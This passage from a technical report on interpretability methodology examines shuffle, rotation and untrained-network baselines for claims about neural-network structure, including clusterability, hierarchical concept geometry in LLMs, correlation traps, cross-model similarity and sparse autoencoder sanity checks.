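Even that recovery doesn't show that the two models have the same features. On a smaller model trained to match brackets, the autoencoder explained 94% to 98% of the variance of Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. A rotation that only lined up the directions of greatest variance could therefore produce a high score. Comparing individual features is a stricter test. In Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's activations in the two models rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after the rotation, still far from a perfect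 match.

### Properties that rotation cannot test

Rotation preserves the spectrum of the activations, the angles between features and the overlap between subspaces, so it can't serve as a null for any of them. Several popular measures for comparing networks are also unaffected by rotation, including centred kernel alignment, representational similarity analysis and Procrustes distance, according to Khosla and Williams. They illustrate this with the first layer of AlexNet, where many filters visibly detect edges. A random rotation blends the filters so thoroughly that hardly any edge detectors remain, yet the two versions are identical under these measures.

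Matching the rotation null is not evidence that a network has learned nothing. The model that Elhage and colleagues trained with independent rotations predicts text as well as the ordinary model, so its residual stream must carry about as much useful information. Yet the kurtosis of that residual stream is almost exactly 3, the value expected for random directions.

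## Shuffling as a baseline

Shuffling randomizes the positions of the numbers without changing their values, unlike a random rotation, which preserves the geometry of a set of vectors but scrambles the axes. This makes shuffling the natural null for claims about arrangement, such as which neurons connect strongly or which tokens lie close together. If $b$ of $K$ shuffled copies are at least as extreme as the real object, the p-value is again $(1+b)/(1+K)$.

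This p-value is valid if the data are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that every reordering is as likely as the one observed. The real arrangement is then equivalent to one more shuffle, so its statistic is equally likely to take any rank among the $K+1$ values. With 99 shuffles, it ranks in the top five 5% of the time, whatever the distribution of the numbers. Ties only make the test more conservative. The added 1s count the real arrangement, because the shuffle could also have produced it. Without them, the p-value could be zero, and false positives would be slightly too common.

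Untrained weights can violate exchangeability too. All singular values of a random orthogonal matrix equal 1, but shuffling the entries of a square one spreads them from near 0 to about 2. A test on the spectrum would therefore reject the null for an untrained network initialized with such matrices.

### Choosing what to shuffle

Each way of shuffling tests a different hypothesis.

| What moves | What stays the same | Null hypothesis |
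|---|---|---|
| All entries of a matrix | The set of values | Position in the matrix doesn't matter |
| Entries within each row | Each row's values, and so its scale | Position within a row doesn't matter |
| Neurons, on one side only | The entries and spectrum of both matrices | A neuron's input weights are unrelated to its output weights |
| Token labels | The whole cloud of token vectors | The geometry is unrelated to what the tokens mean |

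An untrained matrix whose rows have different scales can look structured when compared with copies whose entries are shuffled across the whole matrix, but not when compared with copies shuffled within rows, because those keep each row's scale.

Neurons need care because their order is arbitrary. Take a network with two hidden neurons that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, which gives 1 for the input (2, 1). Swapping the neurons' input weights but not their output weights changes the result to −1. Swapping both restores it to 1, since the neurons have only traded names. In general, if $\phi$ acts on each neuron separately and $P$ is a permutation matrix,

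$$W_2P^\top\,\phi(PW_1x) = W_2P^\top P\,\phi(W_1x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1x).$$

The neurons in a layer of 256 can be relabelled in about $10^{507}$ ways without changing the network's function, but these relabellings are useless as a null. They leave the spectrum, the kurtosis and the connections between neurons unchanged, so every relabelled copy scores the same as the real network and the p-value is 1, however much structure there is. Rotating the residual stream also preserves the network's function, but it can serve as a null because it changes the kurtosis.

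### Clusters of neurons

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, tested whether trained networks divide into groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. They treated the network as a graph, in which the edge between two neurons has the absolute value of their connecting weight. A spectral clustering algorithm then divided the neurons into 12 groups, and they scored the division by its normalised cut:

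$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\ldots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\text{edge weight leaving } X_i}{\text{total edge weight attached to neurons in } X_i}.$$

A lower n-cut means clearer clusters. Divided by the number of groups, the n-cut is roughly the share of a group's edge weight that crosses its boundary. For example, a network might have two pairs of neurons, with an edge of weight 9 inside each pair and one edge of weight 1 between the pairs. The edge weights at each pair's neurons add up to 19, because the inner edge counts once for each end, so the n-cut is $1/19 + 1/19 \approx 0.11$.

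Filan and colleagues trained fully connected classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and pruned many of them until 90% of the weights were zero. Before training, the n-cut was between 10.2 and 10.4, so about 86% of the weight crossed between groups. They compared each trained network with 50 copies in which they had shuffled every weight matrix. For convolutional networks, they shuffled the edges between channels.

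| Network | Trained n-cut | Shuffled n-cut (mean ± s.d.) | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits, unpruned | 10.02 | 10.17 ± 0.04 | 5 of 5 |
| The same, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 ± 0.03 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruned, with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 ± 0.04 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruned, with $L_1$ penalty | 10.06 | 2.72 ± 0.33 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 ± 0.04 | 0 of 5 |
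| VGG, CIFAR-10, pruned, with dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 ± 0.21 | 5 of 5 |

Comparing the trained networks only with untrained ones would have greatly exaggerated the result. In the pruned network without dropout, the n-cut fell from about 10.3 to 8.88, but shuffled copies of that network had an n-cut of 9.18. Roughly four-fifths of the drop therefore came from the change in the weights' values, most of which were now zero, and a fifth came from their arrangement. With dropout, the arrangement accounted for nearly half of the drop. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, calls the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

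The p-values reveal little about the size of the effect. With 50 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, just under 0.02, and many of the networks had that value. Filan and colleagues used 100 shuffles for six networks trained on ImageNet, and all six had significantly lower n-cuts than their shuffled copies. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.125, against 4.185 ± 0.001 for its shuffled copies, a difference of 60 standard deviations but only 1.4%.

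#### Shuffles with clearer clusters than the real network

Networks trained with an $L_1$ penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, had far worse clusters than their shuffled copies. A likely reason is that shuffling all entries changes the total weight of each neuron's connections. If training concentrates the large weights on a few neurons, shuffling spreads them out and leaves many neurons with a single strong connection. Two neurons that share a strong connection and have only weak connections to others form an almost perfect cluster. The rewired brain networks described earlier avoid much of this problem because rewiring preserves each region's number of connections.

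Filan and colleagues ran a similar control on some of their pruned networks by shuffling only the non-zero weights, which keeps every connection in place but changes its strength. These copies had clearer clusters than the fully shuffled ones, especially with dropout, so part of the effect came from which connections pruning had kept. The trained networks still had lower n-cuts than both kinds of copy. But shuffling also changed each neuron's total weight, so this null doesn't fully isolate grouping.

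#### Did learning produce the clusters?

The team trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels to separate the effect of learning from that of taking gradient steps. With 60,000 images, the network learned nothing, and its n-cut after pruning was 9.34, against 9.33 for its shuffles. With 3,000 images and no dropout, the network memorised every label, and its n-cut was 8.75, against 9.15 for its shuffles. A network that has only memorised random labels can therefore form clusters as clear as those in networks trained on real digits.

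A shuffle test can also reject the null hypothesis because of structure that was there before training. Filan and colleagues assigned neurons to ten random groups, strengthened the initial weights within groups and weakened those between them. After training on digits and pruning, these networks had an n-cut of 5.75, against 9.20 for their shuffles, with no loss of accuracy. This was the largest gap among their fully connected digit classifiers, and much of it presumably came from the initial weights. When they also tried penalising poor clustering during training, 7 of 10 small networks had lower n-cuts after pruning than all their shuffles, compared with 4 of 10 without the penalty, but test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%.

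If clusters reflect separate computations, a task with separable parts should produce more of them. The team put two digits side by side and compared a task where both digits were the same with one where the network had to add two different digits. After pruning, the trained networks' n-cuts were 0.11 below those of their shuffles on the first task and 0.72 below on the second. With pictures of clothing in place of digits, the gaps were 0.35 and 0.41, so the difference between the tasks nearly vanished. Contrary to the team's hypothesis, networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines didn't have clearer clusters than networks trained on the lines alone. The n-cut shows that a network has groups, but the evidence that the groups do different jobs is still weak.

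### Hierarchies of concepts

Shuffling token labels is a way to test whether a language model's geometry has anything to do with meaning. The dispute over concept geometry, which opened this report, turned on exactly this kind of baseline. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, took categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by what is a kind of what. They whitened each token's unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$,

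$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,\big(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\big),$$

and estimated a vector $\ell$ for each category from the tokens that belong to it. Their theory predicts that what distinguishes mammals from other animals is perpendicular to what all animals share:

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0.$$

The theory also predicts that a set of categories, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, is represented as the corners of a polytope. Measurements in Gemma-2B agreed with both predictions.

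#### Right angles from made-up categories

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* explains the agreement by whitening and high dimension. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all token vectors exactly perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy would pass. Suppose tokens a, b and c are "bleggs" and a alone is a "lant". Representing each category by the average of its perpendicular unit vectors gives

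$$\ell_{\text{blegg}}\cdot\ell_{\text{lant}} = \tfrac13, \qquad \ell_{\text{blegg}}\cdot\ell_{\text{blegg}} = 3\times\tfrac19 = \tfrac13,$$

so the predicted right angle appears although the words mean nothing. (The post adds the vectors instead of averaging them, which would give −2, but its point holds with the average.) Gemma-2B has far more tokens than its 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make them all perpendicular. Random directions in that space still have cosines of only about 0.022.

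Polytopes are even easier to get from random data. By the post's estimate, it would take more than $10^{300}$ random categories before one fell inside the polytope formed by the others, so finding categories at the corners of a polytope is no evidence about meaning. A graded measure, such as the polytope's size, might still be informative. In the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, one reader drew random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and again found simplices, but they were smaller than those for the animals.

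The critics' example of joy and sadness was weaker. They plotted words for the two emotions and objected that opposites should not look perpendicular. Park replied that they had not estimated a vector for joy in that plot. Using the critics' word lists, he found a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness, ten times the typical value for random directions. The two vectors are neither opposite nor perpendicular, probably because both represent emotions.

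#### New baselines

Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the team added several. One replaced each category's parent with a random category. The cosines were then far from zero, which the team took as a sign that high dimension alone doesn't create the right angles. But this control would give the same result if the vectors were pure noise. If $c$ and $r$ are unrelated vectors of equal length, $c - r$ contains $-r$, so its cosine with $r$ is about −0.71.

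The shuffled unembeddings described at the start are a better control. The right angles remained after that shuffle, as expected from the blegg example. Park and colleagues then estimated each category from a separate random 70% of its tokens, so that the smaller set no longer lay inside the larger one. The cosines stayed near zero with the real unembeddings but moved to about −0.2 with the shuffled ones.

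The same model explains the −0.2. Suppose the word vectors are perpendicular unit vectors, the parent category has $N$ tokens, and each average uses a 70% sample of its category's tokens. The dot product of parent and child is still $1/N$ on average, but the parent's squared length rises to $1/(0.7N)$. The cosine between the parent and the difference (child minus parent) is then −0.24 when the child has half the parent's tokens and −0.19 when it has a third. The shuffled baseline is therefore nonzero because averages of unrelated words are noisy and, with sampling, the parent and child averages no longer share all their noise.

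Real categories avoid this because their members point partly in the same direction, so different samples give nearly the same average. The split-data test is mainly evidence for that shared direction. The right angle is weaker evidence than it seems, because if a parent's vector is the average of its children's vectors, weighted by size, then $\ell_{\text{parent}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{child}}-\ell_{\text{parent}})$ averages exactly zero over the children under the same weighting, whatever the vectors are. The product for an individual child could still be far from zero. Park and colleagues estimate vectors with a linear discriminant, not a plain average, so this holds only roughly for their data.

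#### Evidence for shared directions

The paper's strongest result doesn't depend on vectors being at right angles. Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and projected the remaining words onto it. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, the held-out members scored near 1 and random words near 0. With shuffled unembeddings, the held-out members also scored near 0, so a vector estimated from some mammals does pick out other mammals. Related categories such as mammal and bird also had similar vectors before the shuffle, but not after it.

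That rules out high dimension and set inclusion as explanations, but shuffling assumes that tokens are exchangeable, which is a strong assumption. Vectors may differ between common and rare words, or between nouns and fragments of code, so a category could differ from its shuffled copy for reasons other than shared meaning. The similarity between neighbouring categories makes this less likely. A stricter test would swap labels only among nouns of similar frequency.

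Park and colleagues also tested an intervention in which they added the vector that leads from plant to animal after the model's last layer. This changed the model's preference for animal over plant words by 5.1 on average, and its preference for reptile over mammal words by only −0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.2. After the last layer, the change in preference is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two token vectors, so the intervention measures the same geometry again and isn't independent evidence that the model uses the hierarchy.

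Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simpler origin for the structure. Words that are close in WordNet appear near each other in text more often, and the normalised co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with their distance in the tree. In the fit for a small tree of organisms it is

$$f(\text{distance}) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235\,\times\,\text{distance}},$$

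so bird and fish, two steps apart, have a value about 12 times that of bird and tree, four steps apart. Simple word embeddings such as word2vec are built from the leading eigenvectors of a matrix of these values. Nava and Wyart prove that if co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance, the leading eigenvectors that separate branches do so from coarse to fine. The organism tree splits into plants and animals, then each of those splits again, for instance into birds and fish.

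The same pattern appears in word2vec and in Gemma-2B's unembeddings. The hierarchy in the geometry is therefore real and comes from training on text, but a model could learn it from counts of neighbouring words without any special mechanism for reasoning about categories.

### Outliers that remain after a shuffle

Prakash and Martin link their correlation traps, the outliers that remain in a weight matrix after an element-wise shuffle, to overfitting late in training.

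Their experiments start from grokking, in which a network fits its training data perfectly but does well on new data only after much further training. They kept going long after that point, until test accuracy fell again while training accuracy stayed nearly perfect, a phase they call anti-grokking. The pattern appeared in three settings:

- A fully connected network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits for up to 10 million steps. It had no traps before or during grokking, and an average of 7.5 in the first layer and 1 in the second at the end. With weight decay, which keeps weights small, the counts were 2 and 1, and test accuracy fell less.
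- A one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo a fixed number. Average test accuracy was 40% before grokking, 97% during it and 68% afterwards. The average number of traps per weight matrix was 0, 0 and 4.9.
- An eight-layer GPT-2-style model trained to combine pairs of made-up facts. Traps appeared as test accuracy began to fall.

The counts cleanly separate the late phase from the early one, although both phases have good training accuracy but poor test accuracy. Prakash and Martin interpret the outliers as "structured, non-random correlations". But an outlier in a shuffled matrix must come from the values of the entries, not their arrangement.

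#### How large entries make traps

The first layer of the digit network is a 784-by-200 matrix. By the threshold formula for a hidden signal, a single entry produces an outlier if it exceeds

$$(784 \times 200)^{1/4} \approx 20$$

standard deviations of the other entries. Smaller entries can do it together. One entry of 18 standard deviations stays hidden, but two in the same row or column act as a single signal of strength $18\sqrt2 \approx 25$, which does produce an outlier. If training left 50 such entries, a random shuffle would put about eight pairs of them in a shared row or column. The exact count would then vary from one shuffle to the next, as Prakash and Martin observed.

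The paper's appendices support this explanation. All three layers of the digit network developed extreme weights during anti-grokking, and the paper attributes typical traps to a small group of large or moderately large entries. It also describes "condensed" traps, whose singular vectors spread over many coordinates. A nonzero mean is the most likely cause of these traps after a full shuffle.

Measuring kurtosis would reveal the large entries without computing a spectrum. Fifty entries of 18 standard deviations would raise the kurtosis of a Gaussian matrix of this size from 3 to about 30. Prakash and Martin object that any cut-off for "too large" would be arbitrary. The spectral test does have an advantage here, because its outlier threshold adapts to the matrix's size and noise, but it still detects large weights, not correlations.

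#### The link to overfitting

Extreme weights could still be a useful warning sign, but the evidence is a correlation over time within a few training runs, and long training changes much else. In a separate test with perturbed weights, the digit network's overall weight norm also rose in the last phase, from 16.8 to 27.6 on average. Weight decay reduced both the traps and the loss of accuracy, which is consistent with traps causing overfitting but also with both having a common cause. A more decisive control would be a network that develops equally extreme weights without losing test accuracy.

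Replacing a trap with a random vector weakened the digit network's strong bias towards answering "5". But replacing most traps either lowered test accuracy further or had little effect. In the paper, a trap counts as harmful if replacing it changes test accuracy in either direction, so many "harmful" traps seem to contribute to the network's accuracy.

Prakash and Martin also found many traps in OpenAI's open-weight language models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They suggest that large models may be overfitting, but acknowledge that these counts are only screening evidence. Anyone can repeat the count on public weights with WeightWatcher, the software that computes the power-law exponent $\alpha$. Plotting the largest entries of each flagged layer alongside the count would show what the software had detected.

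### Similarity between models

Shuffles can also calibrate comparisons between networks. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they get larger, even if some are trained on images and others on text. Part of the evidence was that similarity scores between vision and language models rose with model size.

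Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that such scores can rise with size even when the representations are unrelated. Suppose two models represent the same $n$ inputs with independent random vectors of $d_x$ and $d_y$ dimensions, scaled to variance 1. Each entry of their sample cross-covariance matrix $C$ averages zero but has variance $1/(n-1)$. There are $d_xd_y$ entries, so

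$$\mathbb{E}\,\|C\|_F^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}.$$

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular similarity score from 0 to 1, is this quantity divided by a measure of each representation's size. For two independent Gaussian representations of $n$ inputs, both of width $d$, CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, two models with nothing in common would score about 0.8. Real representations use their dimensions unevenly, which lowers this figure, but the baseline still depends on width.

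Depth inflates the scores further because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model this way gives 768 chances for a high score.

#### Calibrating by permutation

Gröger and colleagues keep one model's representations in place and shuffle which input each of the other's belongs to. This keeps both clouds of vectors intact and breaks only the pairing. If $\tau$ is the level that the score exceeds by chance at most 5% of the time, the calibrated score is

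$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

A raw CKA of 0.85 with $\tau = 0.80$ becomes a calibrated score of 0.25. To calibrate the best match over all layers, the method applies the same shuffle to every layer and records the best match in each shuffled copy. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum would still favour deep models. In simulations with independent noise, the calibrated scores stayed at zero and the false-positive rate stayed at or below 5%.

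They then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison on 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairs of vision and language models. They measured convergence by correlating each similarity score with the language models' performance ranking.

| Similarity measure | What it compares | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Overall geometry | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall geometry | 0.89 | 0.39 |
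| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which inputs are close together | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The last measure is the share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that the two models have in common. For $k$ neighbours and $n$ inputs, its chance level is $k/(n-1)$, here 10/1,023 or about 0.01. This doesn't depend on width, so there was little for calibration to correct. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. A test with video models showed the same pattern, but only for the larger video encoders.

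The paper's phrase for the global trend, "largely disappears", is a little strong, because the correlations for overall geometry fell by about half. The study weakens the evidence for global convergence but does not show that there is none.

#### A weak null for a strong claim

Shuffling the pairing only tests whether two models have anything in common. If both models only separated photographs of animals from photographs of buildings, they would share many neighbours, and the test would reject the null. Gröger and colleagues note that exchangeability fails when inputs come in groups, and that the shuffle should then preserve the groups. Shuffling only within each topic would show whether the models also agree on finer distinctions.

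The number of inputs matters for the same reason. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the data, so inputs counted as neighbours may share little more than a topic. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap between vision and language models falls sharply on larger evaluation sets if the number of neighbours stays fixed, but holds steady if that number grows in proportion. The agreement that remained after calibration therefore seems to be mostly about broad neighbourhoods, not about which few inputs are most alike.

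## Untrained networks and random directions as controls

Rotating or shuffling a trained network's weights preserves some of the structure learned in training. A more drastic control repeats the whole analysis with random weights or random directions. This control is especially important for interpretations, because people and language models can find a theme in almost any list of words.

### Labels read from singular vectors

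Vocabulary projection works for any vector with as many entries as the residual stream, including singular vectors of the matrices that read from the stream or write to it. In a 2022 blog post cited by *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (2026), Beren Millidge and Sid Black projected the singular vectors of GPT-2's weights this way and called them "highly interpretable". In one late attention head of GPT-2 medium, the second vector's top tokens were about writing and the seventh's were about social media. The top tokens for a matrix's first vector were usually just very common words.

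They labelled 40 directions in each of 24 feed-forward matrices by hand, and accepted a direction if roughly 70% to 80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. To cover more models, they asked GPT-3 to name a theme for 30 directions per feed-forward matrix, and used a second prompt to check each answer. About 70% to 80% of the directions passed, and more passed in later layers. In the hand labels, the share of directions with a theme fell as the singular values got smaller, but GPT-3 found themes about equally often at every rank tested.

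As a control, Millidge and Black applied the same procedure to random Gaussian matrices and saw no themes. The singular vectors of a Gaussian matrix are random directions, so this control projects random directions onto the trained unembedding. The work on vocabulary kurtosis lacks this comparison. The result is good evidence that the vocabulary alone doesn't give every direction a theme.

However, they describe the result only as an impression and don't report how often GPT-3 found themes in random directions, though they warn that GPT-3 tends to invent themes. The rate is probably above zero, because tokens with similar embeddings tend to score high together even on a random direction. Among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the top token on a random direction scores about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean, and a token needs about 3.4 to reach the top 15. If "dog" comes first and "dogs" has a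 cosine similarity of 0.8 with it, "dogs" has about a 45% chance of making the list, compared with 0.03% for an unrelated token.

A stricter control would draw random directions with the same covariance as the token vectors. If training only turned the large singular vectors towards the directions in which token vectors vary most, the singular vectors' top tokens could look coherent without reflecting anything specific to the matrix.

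#### Near-equal singular values

One reader of the post objected that singular vectors are unstable when their singular values are nearly equal. If two singular values both equal $\nu$, then

$$\nu\,(u_1v_1^\top + u_2v_2^\top) = \nu\,(u_1'v_1'^\top + u_2'v_2'^\top),$$

where the new pairs come from rotating $u_1, u_2$ and $v_1, v_2$ by the same angle. The matrix determines the plane that the two vectors span, but not the vectors themselves. If one vector's tokens were about fire and the other's about courts, a 45-degree rotation would give two equally valid singular vectors that each mixed the two themes.

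When the singular values differ slightly, a little noise has the same effect. Adding independent noise of standard deviation $\epsilon$ to every entry turns two neighbouring vectors into each other by an angle of typically

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{2}\,|\nu_1 - \nu_2|}$$

radians, as long as the result is small. In the 4,096-by-1,024 example from earlier, the average gap between singular values is 0.00125. Changing each entry by about 5% of its typical size ($\epsilon = 0.001$) would turn neighbours in the bulk by about 32 degrees. An outlier at 2.95 would turn by only about one degree in total, so its label is much safer.

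A label can also stay coherent after mixing if the whole subspace has one theme. Millidge and Black noticed that a head often covers a broad concept, with each singular vector representing one aspect of it. Any direction in such a head's 64-dimensional subspace might then have related top tokens. Random directions drawn from within that subspace would test this. If they received coherent labels as often as the singular vectors did, the head would have a theme, but its singular vectors would not be special within the subspace.

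They also removed single vectors from a head. On a prompt that called for "fire", removing the vector whose top tokens were about fire lowered the model's log-probability for that word far more than removing the others did. This links the vector's label to the model's output, although removing a vector that writes towards "fire" is bound to have some such effect. Removing one vector rarely changed the model's overall behaviour.

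#### A method built on the same decomposition

In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, Xue and Andrzejak (2026) use the decomposition to split the feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 models into "detector-effector units", in which one singular vector detects a pattern in the input and controls a coupled vector that shapes the output. They measure how much each unit contributes directly to a prediction. The method needs no training and is orders of magnitude faster than approaches that train a second network, such as sparse autoencoders. The abstract compares it with those approaches but mentions no control with random matrices or directions.

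One of the advantages they claim is fidelity to the original weights, but fidelity can't show that the units are meaningful. Any matrix, including pure noise, is exactly the sum of its singular components. The same is true in any other orthonormal basis $q_1, q_2, \ldots$, because

$$W = \sum_k (Wq_k)\,q_k^\top .$$

A random basis also gives a set of one-dimensional detectors with coupled outputs. To count as evidence of real structure, the singular vectors would need to produce more coherent labels than the random basis, or explain predictions with fewer units than their larger share of the squared norm implies.

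### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

Unlike singular vectors, the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can far outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream. Sparse autoencoders also produce tens of thousands of units, called latents, which researchers label automatically. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether those labels would score lower if the transformer had learned nothing.

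They used Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For each, they trained autoencoders on the residual streams of the trained model and three random versions:

- the model at step 0, before any training
- a model with every weight matrix redrawn from a Gaussian with the trained matrix's mean and variance
- a model redrawn in the same way, except that it kept the trained embedding and unembedding

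They also needed a case where the scores should fail, so they ran the trained model on noise, replacing each token's embedding with a fresh Gaussian vector every time the token appeared.

To score a latent, a language model first describes the texts that activate the latent most. It then receives texts with certain tokens marked and predicts from the description whether the marks show where the latent was active. The score is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a correctly marked example ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

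For Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained and random models overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Reconstruction quality was broadly similar for trained and random models. The researchers sampled 100 latents per autoencoder, which is enough to rule out a large difference in the average score but not a small one.

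The label scores also changed little with the quality of the autoencoder. On Pythia-1B, an autoencoder with a dictionary only twice as wide as the residual stream and four active latents per token reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard one, but its labels scored about the same.

#### A measure that separated them

Heap and colleagues suspected that the latents from random networks were simpler, so they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples, the entropy is

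$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t .$$

A latent that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of about 2.1. Entropy rose with depth in trained models, but in random ones it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way.

In the untrained Pythia-6.9B (step 0), a latent in layer 12 responded to "trainers" in texts about tennis lessons, medical simulators and running shoes. This latent is easy to describe because it responds to a word regardless of its meaning. In the trained model, a latent in layer 8 responded to "Development" and "Authority" in texts about economic development.

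High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is meaningful, since the noise control had the highest entropy. In the random models, latents that responded to many tokens tended to have poor descriptions. Only the trained model had a visible group of latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions, and averaging the label scores hides this group.

### What an untrained network passes on

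The noise control helps explain why random networks score so well. An untrained transformer gives a token the same random vector each time it appears. Much of that vector remains in the residual stream, so an autoencoder can learn a latent for the token.

Random layers also preserve sparse structure in general. Suppose an activation is $x = Dz + \text{noise}$, where $z$ is a long list of features that are mostly zero and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

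$$Wx = (WD)z + W(\text{noise}).$$

Multiplying $x$ by $W$ changes the features' directions but not which inputs they are active on. The features an autoencoder finds in $Wx$ are real, but they come from the text and the embedding.

Nonlinear layers can even make data look sparser than they were. Heap and colleagues generated vectors in 256 dimensions from 512 features, about five of them active at a time, and compared them with Gaussian vectors. At the same reconstruction quality, an autoencoder could describe the structured vectors much more sparsely than the Gaussian ones. Passing both sets through a random two-layer network removed most of this difference, because the network made even the Gaussian vectors easier to describe sparsely. A random network had the same effect on trained word vectors. Heap and colleagues leave open how much of the result in transformers comes from structure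 in the text and how much from the network making its inputs look sparser.

Random transformers can even contain useful computations. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, kept the internal layers at their random initial weights and trained only the embedding layers. These models could do modular arithmetic, decimal addition and associative recall, balance parentheses and reproduce some aspects of natural text. Training determined only how the inputs and outputs were encoded, so the random layers between them had to supply the computation.

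These models show that a working circuit in the internal layers does not prove that training built it there, since training may have made use of a circuit that was already present. Because the models are partly trained, they do not show that an ordinary untrained transformer can add.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Using an untrained transformer as a control tests whether the labels depend on what the transformer learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests what the autoencoder learned by keeping the trained transformer and making parts of the autoencoder random.

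An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides which latents are active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. One baseline fixed the decoder's directions at random. Another fixed the encoder's directions and trained only the encoder's thresholds and the decoder. The third, "soft-frozen" baseline let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more.

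The table shows results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and about 160 active at a time. Probing means predicting a concept, such as the sentiment of a text, from the single best latent. Causal editing means changing latents so that the model changes its answer about one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, but no others.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Causal editing score |
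|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

For automatic labels, where guessing scores 0.5, the soft-frozen baseline scored 0.88 and the trained autoencoder scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders, and that standard evaluations therefore can't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

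The paper's headline comparison overstates how closely the baselines match the trained autoencoder, because it uses the best baseline for each measure. Its 0.69 for probing comes from the random decoder and its 0.73 for editing from the soft-frozen decoder. No single baseline does as well as the trained autoencoder on every measure. Across three layers in two language models, the trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, even with only three seeds each.

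#### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

The closest matches mostly come from the soft-frozen baseline, which has a lot of room to learn. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, so it can have the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,l,$$

where $r$ is the random start and $l$ is any perpendicular direction that training chooses. Such a latent can have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature in the model. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a typical cosine between random directions is 0.02, so 0.6 is nearly 30 times what chance would give.

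Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability of less than $10^{-315}$ that a given feature lies within the permitted range of any latent. They infer that the baseline must work through tiny adjustments to random directions. Their calculation shows that an exact match is unlikely, but a cosine of 0.6 may be enough to score well. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, explained variance fell to 0.69, the probing score to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68. Even that limit allows a latent to have a cosine of about 0.3 with a chosen feature.

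The baselines with fully fixed parts are cleaner nulls, although they test different things. A random decoder still lets the encoder learn which texts activate each latent. Labels describe those texts, so good labels for this baseline would not be surprising. A random encoder is the better null for labels. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the trained average was 0.90. Random activation patterns therefore give some convincing labels, but far fewer than trained ones.

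#### Reconstruction with random directions

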